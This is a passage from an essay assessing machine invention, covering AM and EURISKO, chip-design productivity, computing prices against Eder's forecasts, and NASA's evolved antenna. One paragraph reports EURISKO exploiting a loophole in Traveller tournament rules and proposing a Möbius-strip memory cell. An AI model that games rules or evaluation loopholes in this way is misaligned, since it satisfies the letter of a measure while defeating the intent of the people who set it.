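Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of research built on impressive programs whose theoretical content is unclear, and found its techniques "somewhat obscure". This is a serious problem for any claim of machine discovery, because without knowing what the rules did, a reader can't tell how much of the answer was already in them. We therefore can't conclude that AM owed less to its author than an evolved filter does just because AM had no specification to meet. Lenat accepted part of the criticism. The thesis presented 243 rules, but the program had about 150, some of them very large.

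Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, answered that much of AM's power came from how it represented concepts. AM stored each concept as a short program in LISP, a language closely tied to the foundations of mathematics, so a small change to the code of one mathematical concept often produced another. The same kind of change to a heuristic almost always produced a useless rule, until Lenat designed a new language in which small changes to heuristics made sense. The explanation is plausible, but it also supports much of the critics' case, since it implies that the search did well where people had fitted the language to the subject.

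Ken Haase of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology partly rebuilt both programs. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he found that AM's step from sets to numbers depended on a heuristic that the program used only once. This step produced a class of lists of identical tokens. Lenat connected the tokens to the idea of quantity by naming the class "Numbers".

Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, complained that Lenat had offered three explanations of AM and that nobody had rigorously tested any of them. Dietterich suspected that AM's operations produced so many interesting concepts that the heuristics hardly mattered. He cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose own operators had rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms by brute force. The chip experiments suggest that heuristics do matter, since there they succeeded where exhaustive search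 had mostly failed. *Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation* (2011) credits Lenat with showing that heuristics for mathematical discovery can be formalised. That seems right, but it is a smaller claim than saying AM discovered arithmetic unaided.

Few outsiders could check any of this until November 2023, when a programmer searched for file names printed in Lenat's thesis and found the code in a public archive of Stanford's old files. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a password protected the files until Lenat's death. Another user has since run EURISKO "with almost no changes", so the program was real and the surviving code works.

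In notes to *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, the same programmer warns that one AM file is much newer than the rest, so a run might not match what the thesis describes. The code alone also can't show whether the 60/40 split is right. Testing that would require running EURISKO with and without someone weeding its output each morning.

*Executable Archaeology* (2026) revived the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and corrected its reputation. The version they published in 1956 could find the steps of a proof and recognise that a proof existed, but it could not assemble or print the proof. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AM or EURISKO.

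### Needs, simulators, failures and products

Even if the machines deserve most of the credit for their designs, other objections limit what those designs say about the pace of technology.

Matching a known invention, such as Black's negative feedback, is easier than finding a new need. This objection still partly applies to the two new controllers, because engineers had wanted better tuning rules for decades. AM chose its own topics, but it used standards of interest that Lenat had written and soon ran out of good topics. The objection is sound, but it only slightly weakens the case for Eder's crossover, because design engineers usually work to somebody else's specification. It weakens the case for Good's intelligence explosion more, because the machines would have to keep finding things worth improving.

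A tighter limit is the need for a fast and accurate simulator. Traveller was an ideal case because a loophole in the rules worked as well in the tournament as in the simulation. For example, the first hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. A loophole in a circuit simulator is an error that someone discovers after building the circuit. Johnson mentions a EURISKO memory cell that would have worked most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip.

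Circuits also have unusually good simulators. If each of EURISKO's 10,000 battles had been a one-day laboratory test, running them one after another would have taken 27 years. Cheaper computing speeds up invention mainly where people already have equations they trust, so results from circuits are a poor guide to fields such as medicine.

Selective reporting is harder to assess, because Koza's 36 results come without a list of the problems his group tried and abandoned. Lenat reported more of what didn't work. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting, of which 11 were valuable new heuristics. None of the 11 was both powerful and specific to mathematics. Whenever the program modified its own control code, it introduced bugs.

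A few failures would increase the human work behind each of Koza's successes, though they would not make those successes less real. If the method solved one problem in ten, people would have to set up ten problems, on average, to get one success.

Finally, the main weakness of LaTorra's argument about deployment is that a circuit diagram is not a product. Gibbons's laboratory device showed that EURISKO's design worked, but a manufacturer would still have had to combine many such devices into a useful chip and make that chip reliably. Lenat and colleagues themselves worried about yield, since any very large structure was bound to contain many faults. Engineers would also have had to verify the whole design before production, which by 2003 was the largest cost in designing a chip.

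## What design software had done for chip makers by 2003

By 2003, chip makers had tried automated design on a far larger scale than Koza or Lenat. Their engineers relied every day on design automation, software that does part of an engineer's design work, and their companies had to manufacture and sell the results. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2003), or ITRS, in which the industry set out the technology it would need over the next 15 years, estimates that about 6,000 people worldwide worked on developing these tools. Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues credit 839 experts with contributing to the 2001 edition. The roadmap's chapter on design estimates how much more an engineer could design in 2003 than in 1990.

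### From specification to layout

A chip begins as a written list of requirements. Engineers decide what the system must do, which parts will be hardware and which software, and how to divide the hardware into blocks. They then describe each block at the register-transfer level (RTL). An RTL description looks like a computer program and specifies which data move between registers, the chip's small internal stores, at each clock tick, and what happens to the data on the way.

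In 2003 people still did most of the design work up to and including the register-transfer level (RTL) code, and software did most of the work after that. A synthesis program translated the RTL into logic gates, tiny circuits that each compute a simple function such as NAND. A place-and-route program then positioned the gates and drew the wires between them. This produced a file of shapes, which the factory used to make the masks for printing the chip.

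Nobody could have drawn a whole chip of this kind by hand. Spencer and Seitz (1997), in *Engines of Progress*, describe a plot of a quarter-millimetre-wide piece of a chip. At that scale, a complete state-of-the-art chip would have filled 6,400 pages.

Finding the best layout is too hard for any computer, so the programs used heuristics, and their results could be erratic. Renaming the parts in the input, which changes nothing about the circuit, could change the quality of a commercial tool's layout by 30%. Laying out several million gates still counts as machine-driven invention, but of a limited sort, because people had already decided exactly what the chip would do. Commercial software gave much less help with analogue circuits, the kind Koza's group evolved, and the ITRS listed analogue design as a bottleneck.

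### A 31-fold gain

The ITRS measures design productivity in logic gates per designer-year. The market research firm Gartner/Dataquest put it at 4,000 in 1990, when RTL design began, and estimated how much each later innovation had added. The last column of the table shows each row's share of the total gain. Because the gains multiply, each share is the logarithm of that row's multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total multiplier.

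| Year | Innovation | Gates per designer-year | Multiplier | Share of gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | RTL design (starting point) | 4,000 | | |
| 1993 | Automatic placement and routing of blocks | 5,550 | 1.39 | 10% |
| 1995 | "Tall thin" engineers, who take a block all the way from RTL to layout | 9,090 | 1.64 | 14% |
| 1997 | Reuse of blocks of 2,500 to 74,999 gates | 40,000 | 4.40 | 43% |
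| 1999 | Reuse of blocks of 75,000 to 1 million gates | 56,000 | 1.40 | 10% |
| 2001 | A single integrated set of tools from RTL to layout | 91,000 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 2003 | Software that splits a design into blocks and verifies them | 125,000 | 1.37 | 9% |

Productivity rose 31-fold in 13 years, or about 30% a year. The text beside the table gives 39.6% a year, which is probably a mistake, because that rate would have brought the 2003 figure to about 306,000 gates. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) gave 32.8% a year for 1990 to 2001, which matches the roadmap's own start and end figures.

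The ITRS states the gain in two more striking ways. A million gates took 250 designers in 1990 and eight in 2003. The reference chip, a low-power processor for a handheld organiser, cost about $20 million to design in 2003 and would have cost $630 million without the innovations in the table. These are not separate pieces of evidence, however. The number of designers is just a million divided by the productivity figure, and the cost comes from a simple model:

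design cost = (G ÷ P) × (w + t)

G is the number of gates on the chip, P the number of gates one designer completes in a year, w the yearly cost of an engineer and t the yearly cost of that engineer's software. The chip had 4.9 million gates, which takes 39 designer-years at 125,000 gates a year. The model starts with $181,568 for an engineer and $99,301 for software in 1990 and raises them by 5% and 3.9% a year. By 2003 they total about $506,000, so designing the chip costs just under $20 million. Setting P back to 4,000 gives 1,225 designer-years and about $620 million, close to the published figure.

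Without the software, a company would have made a simpler chip for an organiser rather than spend 1,225 designer-years on this one, so no company actually saved the $630 million.

### How much of it was software

The two rows for reuse account for 53% of the gain. Together they raised productivity about sixfold, and everything else raised it about fivefold. Reuse means putting a previously designed block into a new chip. A designer who inserts a finished block of 50,000 gates adds all of them to the count, although another engineer did most of the work years before. The saving is real, as it was with Koza's reusable circuit functions, but it comes from spreading human work over more products.

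Only three rows are plainly software: placement and routing, the integrated tools and the verification program. They multiply to 3.1, or about 9% a year. The 3.1 is far short of 31, although it probably understates what software did. RTL synthesis was already part of the 1990 starting point, and better tools must have helped one engineer take over jobs once done by several.

The figures are also less reliable than their precision implies. A Japanese industry group estimated that a designer in 1999 could complete 360,000 gates of new logic a year, or 720,000 of reused logic, which is more than 6 and 12 times Dataquest's 56,000 for the same year. The ITRS attributes the difference to different market segments and degrees of customisation. Its own table of requirements is also hard to reconcile with Dataquest's figures. The table lists 1.9 million transistors per designer-year for 2003, or about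 475,000 gates at the four transistors per gate that the ITRS uses elsewhere.

An error in the level would not affect the growth rate much if it stayed the same from year to year, but there is no evidence that it did. The share for reuse is also uncertain. In the Japanese estimate, a reused gate takes half the work of a new one, because engineers still have to learn how the block works, connect it and check it. By that estimate, reuse could at most double productivity, far less than the sixfold gain in Dataquest's figures. The 2003 table gives 125,000 as the current value, but the 2001 edition had already listed the same number as a forecast for 2003, so it may never have been measured.

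### The design productivity gap

Despite this progress, the 2003 edition called the cost of design "the greatest threat to continuation of the semiconductor roadmap", as did the 2001 edition and ITRS (2007). The reason was that the number of transistors that fitted on a chip grew faster than engineers' ability to put them to use, a problem the industry called the design productivity gap.

Estimates of the gap varied widely. William Spencer of the chip-making consortium SEMATECH estimated that chip complexity was growing about 60% a year and design productivity about 20%, rates that would widen the gap 18-fold in a decade. The ITRS figures imply a milder problem. Its working group wanted design productivity to more than double with each generation of manufacturing technology. Growth of 30% a year achieves that if generations are three years apart, but gives only a factor of 1.7 if they are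 two years apart. According to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), the roadmap committee had shortened its doubling time from three years to two in the late 1990s, partly because the technology allowed it and partly because of competition. Designers who had been keeping up therefore fell behind, although they had not slowed down.

A companion chapter from 2001, which the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) later put online, projects the consequences for a chip of one square centimetre, assuming a fixed budget of ten designer-years and productivity growth of 42% per generation. On these assumptions, designers in 2016 would be able to fill only about 5% of the chip with logic, and the rest would have to be memory, which software can generate with almost no human effort.

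Design costs were already rising. Between the 2001 and 2003 editions, estimated productivity rose 37%, but the reference chip grew from 3 million to 4.9 million gates, and its design cost increased from $15 million to $20 million.

Automation had also moved the bottleneck to verification, the work of checking that a design does what its makers intended. By 2003 the problem had reached "crisis proportions". Verification engineers outnumbered designers on microprocessor teams, and the 2001 edition had put the ratio at two to one. Many errors still got through. In *Verification = IP = Verification = IP =*, Aart de Geus (2004), the chief executive of the design-software company Synopsys, cited a survey in which 61% of chip designs had to go back to the factory at least once and 71% of those had functional errors, so more than four in ten of all designs went back with functional errors.

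Software for the finished chip was a bigger expense still. It could account for 80% of the cost of developing an embedded system, which is a computer built into another product, such as a phone. Even if a program then designed the hardware for free, the total cost would fall by only a fifth. These figures illustrate Hanson's argument about bottlenecks in an industry that had spent years automating one of its inputs.

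The gap never became the disaster that the industry had feared. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, repeats SEMATECH's warning, though he gives 40% for manufacturing where Spencer gave 60% for complexity, and notes that the industry never felt the effects. Foster (2017), in the talk *Trends in Functional Verification*, credits automation and reuse with closing the gap. He worked for Mentor Graphics, which sold design automation tools, and one of his measures overstates their benefit. It divides all the transistors that factories produce by the number of electronic engineers, so every extra copy of an old chip counts as design productivity. His survey of projects is more useful. It shows that verification still took 55% of the average project's time in 2016, and that demand for verification engineers had grown about three times as fast as demand for designers.

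The ITRS working group also had a stake, since it was complaining that companies invested far more in manufacturing technology than in design. It warned that costs would become prohibitive if new design tools stopped appearing, which did not happen.

### Did chips improve any faster?

In DeepChip's *Aart on 90 nm Design Issues* (2004), de Geus said his industry's job was to "keep design on pace with Moore's law", the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. As a seller of design software, he had good reason to claim more if he could. The roadmap was equally modest. It called for productivity to rise about 59-fold between 2003 and 2018, or 31% a year, nearly the same rate as before. Over those 15 years the time to design a new chip would fall only from 12 months to nine, and almost all the extra productivity would go into designing bigger chips.

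Manufacturing a chip took weeks. Design and verification took months or years, and their finishing dates were much less certain, so a real speed-up would have shown up in design.

Microprocessor performance grew by 28% a year from 1971 to 1989, by 50% from 1990 to 2000 and by 23% from 2001 to 2008, according to Pillai's *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*. Pillai's model attributes the acceleration to the companies that make manufacturing equipment, which began to deliver better machines more often, so the faster growth of the 1990s supports LaTorra less than it might seem to. The model attributes the slowdown to chip designs that got less out of each additional transistor, after the old approach to design had produced processors that overheated.

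This is one economist's model, and better design tools may have been necessary for the faster pace even if they did not cause it. But they clearly were not sufficient, since progress fell back to less than half its earlier rate just when designers were, by the industry's figures, more productive than ever. Gates per designer-year measure how much a team can design, not how good the result is. The ITRS itself mentions a "Law of Observed Functionality", notorious in consumer electronics, under which the number of transistors grows exponentially while their usefulness to the customer grows only linearly.

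The 31-fold gain therefore looks like part of the reason computing kept getting cheaper at its usual rate. Engineers had automated enough of their work to avoid the levelling-off that Vinge had thought possible in 1993. They would need more automation just to keep Eder's halving time at 18 months, and there is no sign in these figures that automation had been shortening it.

The software also had not replaced the engineers, which Eder's economic crossover requires. In the cost model, each engineer in 2003 cost about $342,000 a year and worked with tools costing $163,000. Pay rose faster than the price of tools, so labour made up a growing share of the design budget. As software took over one task after another, chip makers gave the engineers larger chips to design.

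The evidence on how quickly chip makers could put new design tools to use is mixed. The ITRS working group pointed out that a better design tool can be useful as soon as it exists, whereas a new generation of manufacturing can't be used until every part is ready, which favours LaTorra's view. But connecting tools from different suppliers accounted for an estimated 30% of total design costs, and block reuse had still "not yet permeated the system design process" after the ITRS had called for it in several editions. Chip makers had these problems even though they employed many computer engineers and were adopting the methods for their own work.

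## Why computers took years to pay off

Chip makers were unusual customers for computers. Most firms bought them to keep accounts, run machines or track stock. LaTorra's test of deployment is a rise in productivity, and computers were slow to produce one for these ordinary users.

### The productivity paradox

The economist Robert Solow wrote in a 1987 book review, *We'd Better Watch Out*, that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He was criticizing two writers who announced a revolution in programmable automation but excused themselves from showing that it had changed productivity growth. Everyone felt they were living through a technological revolution, he wrote, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including Japan. Economists came to call this the productivity paradox. In the United States, output per hour of work grew 3.4% a year from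 1948 to 1973 but 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) lists several explanations, one of which is that computers were a small part of the economy's capital. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) cites estimates that computers supplied less than 2% of the services of American business equipment in 1979 and 13.8% by 1990. Even very profitable computers could not have moved the national figures much when Solow was writing. But this is a delay in buying computers, which falling prices would end. Eder's formula already has a term for prices, so his seven years have to cover what happens after the machine is affordable.

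By 2003 the productivity paradox had mostly been resolved. *Information Technology and Economic Performance*, a review of more than 50 studies published that March by Dedrick, Gurbaxani and Kraemer, judged it "effectively refuted" because firms and countries that invested more in computing had faster productivity growth. Economists still disagreed about how much of the late-1990s boom would last.

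### Electric motors and the factories around them

The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that the delay was not unusual. His *Computer and Dynamo* treats the computer and the dynamo, an electric generator, as "general purpose engines". Electricity had also taken decades to measurably raise productivity.

A steam-powered factory of the 1880s had one engine, which turned metal shafts running the length of each floor under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to them. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. In the 1890s, some gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Eventually they put a motor on every machine and took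 the shafts down.

The energy saving mattered much less than the gain in output. Driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving came to less than 1% of total cost. Manufacturers who gave each machine its own motor often reported 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. These were their own estimates, which an engineering professor summarised in 1901, and enthusiasts may have been the most likely to report. Without shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings.

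Factories took decades to switch to electric motors, which first drove their machinery in about 1883. Motors provided less than 5% of the power for machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than one percentage point a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. From 1919 to 1929, it grew more than five points a year faster. David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked and that their owners could not profitably replace.

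The surge had other causes besides electricity. David and Wright give as much attention to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which helped make industrial labour 50 to 70% more expensive, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's 1990 paper, attributes about half of the acceleration to the spread of motors.

The surge began in 1919, 36 years after 1883, which is about five times Eder's seven-year lag. But Eder starts counting when the machine becomes cheap enough, and the price of electricity from power companies didn't fall substantially until around 1914 to 1917. The surge began two to five years after that and lasted ten years. Seven years is a reasonable guess on that count, although it leaves out the three decades manufacturers had already spent learning to use motors.

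David and Wright themselves warn against this sort of arithmetic. They think the history shows that disappointment with computers was premature, but that it can't be used to prove a surge will follow or to predict when.

Britain's experience partly supports LaTorra. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright explain that a country that adopts a technology later can avoid many of the pioneer's mistakes. A firm that had already rebuilt its work around personal computers might likewise have less to change when an inventing machine arrived. But faster adoption did not bring Britain an equal payoff. The same measure of productivity rose only 1.9% a year in British manufacturing from 1924 to 1937.

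### Brynjolfsson and Hitt's firms

The most direct evidence for a lag of several years comes from *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003), which studied 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers contributed about as much to output as a normal investment would. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times greater. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the difference to slow and costly investment in other things computers need, such as new procedures and trained staff.

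These results support a lag of roughly Eder's seven years, but Eder is not known to have drawn on them. Brynjolfsson and Hitt published the study in November 2003, ten months after the exchange. A draft dates from April 2000, but nothing mike99 quotes from Eder connects the seven-year figure to it.

In that draft, which has the same main title and covers about 600 firms, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) explain the method. For each firm they calculated how much output had grown beyond what its added labour and ordinary capital would account for. They then fitted

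a = β × c + error

Here a is the unexplained growth in output and c is the growth in the firm's stock of computers, both over the same number of years. Computers accounted for about 1% of the firms' input costs, so a β of 0.01 means that computers added just as much value as they cost. A higher β means that they added more than they apparently cost.

| Years between the two dates | β, basic estimate | β, corrected estimate |
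| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.036 |

The corrected column addresses a serious rival explanation, that measurement error only makes the benefits of computers look delayed. Any count of a firm's computers contains errors, which can be larger than the real change over one year but matter less over seven, when the real change is larger. Short comparisons would then understate what computers contribute even if the benefits were immediate. Successful firms may also buy more computers because they are successful. To allow for both problems, Brynjolfsson and Hitt predicted each firm's purchases from other facts, such as energy prices and how many of its personal computers were already networked.

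The draft concludes that the upward trend survives the correction, but the trend is hard to see in these figures, where β is higher at three years than at four, five or six. Other results support it better. Leaving labour out of the calculation gives a steady rise from 0.009 to 0.044. Spending on research and development shows no similar rise, which is some evidence that the method does not produce one automatically. The delay is probably real, but its length is uncertain.

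Counting hidden costs also shrinks the fivefold difference. Software and support staff can cost several times as much as the hardware, and firms' accounts often record them elsewhere. After a rough adjustment for misclassified equipment and staff, the estimated return on a dollar's worth of computing is $1.20 in the short run and $1.80 in the long run, an increase of 50%.

A firm's growth in computers over seven years includes machines it bought in the last month, so the average added computer had been in use for about half that time or less. The five to seven years therefore don't measure how long any one computer took to pay off. Returns may also have kept rising after seven years, which is the longest comparison that eight years of data allow.

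In Eder's formula, computers become useful only after a lag. In these firms, they were useful from the first year and became more useful over time. If machines that invent followed the same course, some of their effect on technology would come well before Eder's date, and the full effect might come after it.

### Dividing up the seven years

The lag includes designing whatever the new computers are for, testing it, producing it and reorganising the work around it. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that design takes two years, testing one and reorganisation four, that each stage waits for the one before, and that production goes on during the reorganisation. If machines made design k times as fast, the lag in years would be

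L = 2 ÷ k + 1 + 4

A tenfold speed-up cuts the seven years only to 5.2. Eder's range of 2015 to 2030 would become roughly 2013 to 2028.

| Illustrative case | Design | Testing | Reorganisation | Total years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eder's lag | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Design ten times as fast | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Instant design | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Reorganisation twice as fast | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
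| Design ten times as fast, the other stages twice as fast | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.7 |

With this invented split of time between stages, doubling the speed of reorganisation saves as much time as making design instantaneous. If a product instead took eight parts design to one part everything else, faster design would give LaTorra most of what he wanted. But the findings of Devine and of Brynjolfsson and Hitt suggest that reorganisation is the longer stage for general-purpose machines.

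The machines LaTorra had read about could shorten design, and also testing where a simulator can replace the laboratory. Production depends on factories and suppliers, though better organisation can speed it up a good deal. Brynjolfsson and Hitt report in *Beyond Computation* that Dell could sell computers with a new Intel processor within seven days of its release, while some competitors needed eight weeks or more. Dell gained that speed without an inventing machine, by taking orders online and building each computer to order.

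Reorganisation is harder to speed up because so much of it involves changing habits. Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe a medical products manufacturer, which they call MacroMed, that bought flexible computer-controlled machinery to make a wider variety of products. Its workers had learned never to stop a machine to change products, and the new machinery was flexible enough that they kept running it much like the old. Managers eventually moved the machinery to a new site with young, handpicked employees. Productivity then rose so much that the managers had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

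### A machine in place of an engineer

The MacroMed case can also support LaTorra's view. The new machinery worked well once the company put it where nobody had old habits to unlearn, and a machine that replaced an engineer would likewise leave few habits to change. Better software could also speed up the slow stages by simulating more of the tests or training staff.

Computers can pay off quickly when they simply replace manual work. The hospital supplier Baxter spent about $30 million on a system that let hospitals order electronically, replacing forms that its sales representatives had filled in by hand. The system saved $10 to $15 million a year and cost about $3 million a year to run. If the savings are before running costs, Baxter recovered its money in two and a half to four and a half years. But its managers thought the extra sales to hospitals that used the system were a larger benefit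 than the savings.

The history of the electric motor shows the weak point in LaTorra's case. Manufacturers who simply replaced a steam engine with a motor needed hardly any reorganisation, but they gained little. Similarly, a firm that added an inventing machine and changed nothing else would save the engineers' pay and some time, but most of its costs and delays would remain. The saving could still be large for a firm whose main business is design, such as one that sells circuit designs to chip makers. The argument for a much shorter lag is therefore plausible for design firms but weak for the economy as a whole, where LaTorra was looking for higher productivity.

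Brynjolfsson and Hitt's method could settle much of this if enough firms used inventing machines. If LaTorra is right, the machines should contribute nearly as much over one year as over seven, at least in firms that use them in place of engineers. If the gains depend on how quickly firms reorganise, the contribution should be larger over longer periods, and new firms should benefit sooner than old ones with the same machines. Records of when each design was finished, tested, produced and first used profitably would show which stage had shortened.

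## Cheap computing arrives while machine design stays specialised, 2004 to 2024

Eder's calculation starts from the price of computing, and his price forecasts can be checked against records since 2003. He expected a TFLOP/s to cost $30,000 in 2008 and $30 in 2023, his earliest and latest dates for economic crossover. He did not specify the arithmetic precision required, and the date when a TFLOP/s costs $30 depends heavily on it.

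### The $30,000 teraflop and the $30 teraflop

Double precision stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits. Single precision uses 32 bits and keeps about seven, and 16-bit arithmetic keeps about three. Circuit simulators such as SPICE normally need double precision because small errors build up over a long calculation. Neural networks, the trained models behind most current AI, work well with 16 bits or fewer.

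The price of computing speed depends on numerical precision. In October 2017, a home-built computer with three AMD graphics cards cost about $2,050. Its peak speed was 75 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, 38 at 32 bits and 2.6 at 64 bits, so each TFLOP/s cost about $27, $54 or $790, respectively.

The price of computing fell to $30,000 per TFLOP/s earlier than forecast. In August 2003, a cluster of ordinary computers called KASY0 reached 0.471 TFLOP/s in single precision for less than $39,500, or about $84,000 per TFLOP/s. That was less than a third of the starting price that Eder's figures imply for January. By November 2006, $600 bought a GeForce 8800 GTX, a video game graphics card with a peak of about 0.35 TFLOP/s, or about $1,700 per TFLOP/s. Some older cards may have passed the $30,000 mark first, but Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* leaves out cards from before 2006 because they predate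 general-purpose computing on graphics chips and most have no published performance figures. Double-precision computing took slightly longer to reach that price. A small cluster called Microwulf still cost $48,000 per TFLOP/s in August 2007, and AMD's Radeon HD 4870 brought the price down to roughly $1,250 in June 2008.

The best single-precision evidence for the $30 teraflop is AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), which puts the cheapest card of 2017 at $30 per TFLOP/s in 2019 dollars. The group offered a $20 bounty to anyone who could find a cheaper one, and nobody claimed it. The figure is rounded and could be from $25 to $35, but by September 2020 a $700 card offered a teraflop for under $24.

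Large AI systems mostly run on more expensive data-centre chips with more memory and faster connections. Epoch AI estimated what buyers paid for these chips from 2023 to 2025, weighting each operation by its number of bits. Its averages convert to about $29 per TFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic in early 2023 and $11 at the end of 2025.

The price of double-precision (64-bit) computing had not fallen to $30 per TFLOP/s by 2025. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's best chips peaked in 2022 and then declined, as the company gave chip space to less precise arithmetic. AMD's best chip of 2025 reached about 79 TFLOP/s at 64 bits, 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's. It would have had to sell for less than $2,400 to meet the threshold, but data-centre chips cost several times that.

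| Precision | $30,000 per TFLOP/s (Eder: 2008) | $30 per TFLOP/s (Eder: 2023) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64-bit | 2007 or 2008 | Not by 2025 |
| 32-bit | By November 2006 | About 2017 for a gaming card |
| 16-bit | By November 2006 | 2017 for a gaming card, about 2023 for the average AI chip |

The 16-bit and 32-bit dates in the first column are the same because early graphics cards had no separate 16-bit hardware. Most of these prices cover the chip or card alone. In November 2020, a complete computer with three of the $700 cards still cost just over $31 per TFLOP/s.

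Eder's price forecast was therefore good, and if anything cautious for neural networks. The rest of the calculation was less accurate. At late 2006 prices, $3 million would have bought graphics cards with a combined peak of more than 1,700 TFLOP/s, well above Koza's estimate of the human brain's computing power. Seven years later, no program could do an engineer's general design work at any price. Either the brain's computing power is near or above the top of Eder's range, or hardware was not the bottleneck, as Vinge had begun to suspect in 2003.

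### A slower halving time

Eder's figures imply that computing prices halve every 18 months, but after 2006 they mostly fell more slowly. Epoch AI compared 470 graphics cards released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. At that rate, computing that cost $300,000 in January 2003 would have cost $30,000 in 2011 and would cost $30 in 2035.

Prices still fell ahead of Eder's schedule because of one large drop. The price of a single-precision teraflop fell almost 50-fold in the little over three years between KASY0 and the GeForce 8800 GTX, which would have taken more than eight years at Eder's rate. Mass-produced gaming hardware had become usable for other work. Part of the drop is an artefact, because KASY0's speed was measured in a benchmark, while the card's is a theoretical maximum that few programs reach.

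| Source | Hardware | Precision | Years for the price to halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Graphics cards, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.5 |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest cards on sale, 2011–2020 | 32-bit | 5.1 |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest cards on sale, 2015–2020 | 16-bit | 3.0 |
| AI Impacts | The same, multiply-and-add operations only | 16-bit | 1.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 2.0 |
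| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 2.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-centre chips with few 64-bit units | 64-bit | 14.4 |
| Epoch AI | AI chips bought, 2023–2025 | Adjusted for bits | 1.7 |

Only one row matches Eder's 18 months, and Epoch AI distrusts it because it rests on nine data points. The last row comes close, but performance per dollar in those three years hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* describes a faster rate, taken from a list of record-cheap machines on which prices fell tenfold every three years from 1997 to 2015. The group could not substantiate the 2015 entry, which was more than ten times cheaper than anything it found for sale.

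Much of the gain at 16 bits came from specialisation. In 2017, NVIDIA added Tensor Cores, units that multiply and add small grids of numbers. These and the 16-bit hardware it had introduced a year earlier raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Memory improved much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rate at which a chip can fetch data per dollar rose only 7.8% a year, doubling every nine years. A processor does no arithmetic while it waits for data, so useful computing has become cheaper more slowly than the table suggests.

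The computing that became cheap also suited neural networks better than the circuit simulations behind Koza's inventions, which need 64-bit arithmetic.

### An antenna for three satellites

Genetic programming still had successes after 2003. The best known were the antennas that flew on NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which consisted of three 25-kilogram satellites, each about half a metre across. Jason Lohn of NASA's Ames Research Center, a protégé of Koza's, evolved the antennas with colleagues. According to Popular Science's *John Koza Has Built an Invention Machine*, Lohn had no background in antenna design and thought the result looked like a bent paper clip.

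As Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe it, the computer evolved small programs for drawing a wire. One instruction added a straight piece of a given length, and three others turned the drawing direction about each axis. The search determined the number of pieces, their lengths and where the wire bent. A simulator then calculated how each antenna would perform.

People had specified a good deal beforehand. They chose a wire antenna with four identical arms, so the program had to draw only one arm and copy it. They fixed the thickness of the wire, and the mission required an antenna that weighed under 165 grams and fitted in a cylinder 15 centimetres high and wide. The fitness measure, which the search tried to make as small as possible, multiplied three scores:

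F = reflection × gain error × weak spots

Reflection is a penalty for signal that bounces back towards the transmitter. Gain is the strength of the signal in a given direction, and the error is how far the gain falls short of the target. The last score counts the directions in which the signal was too weak.

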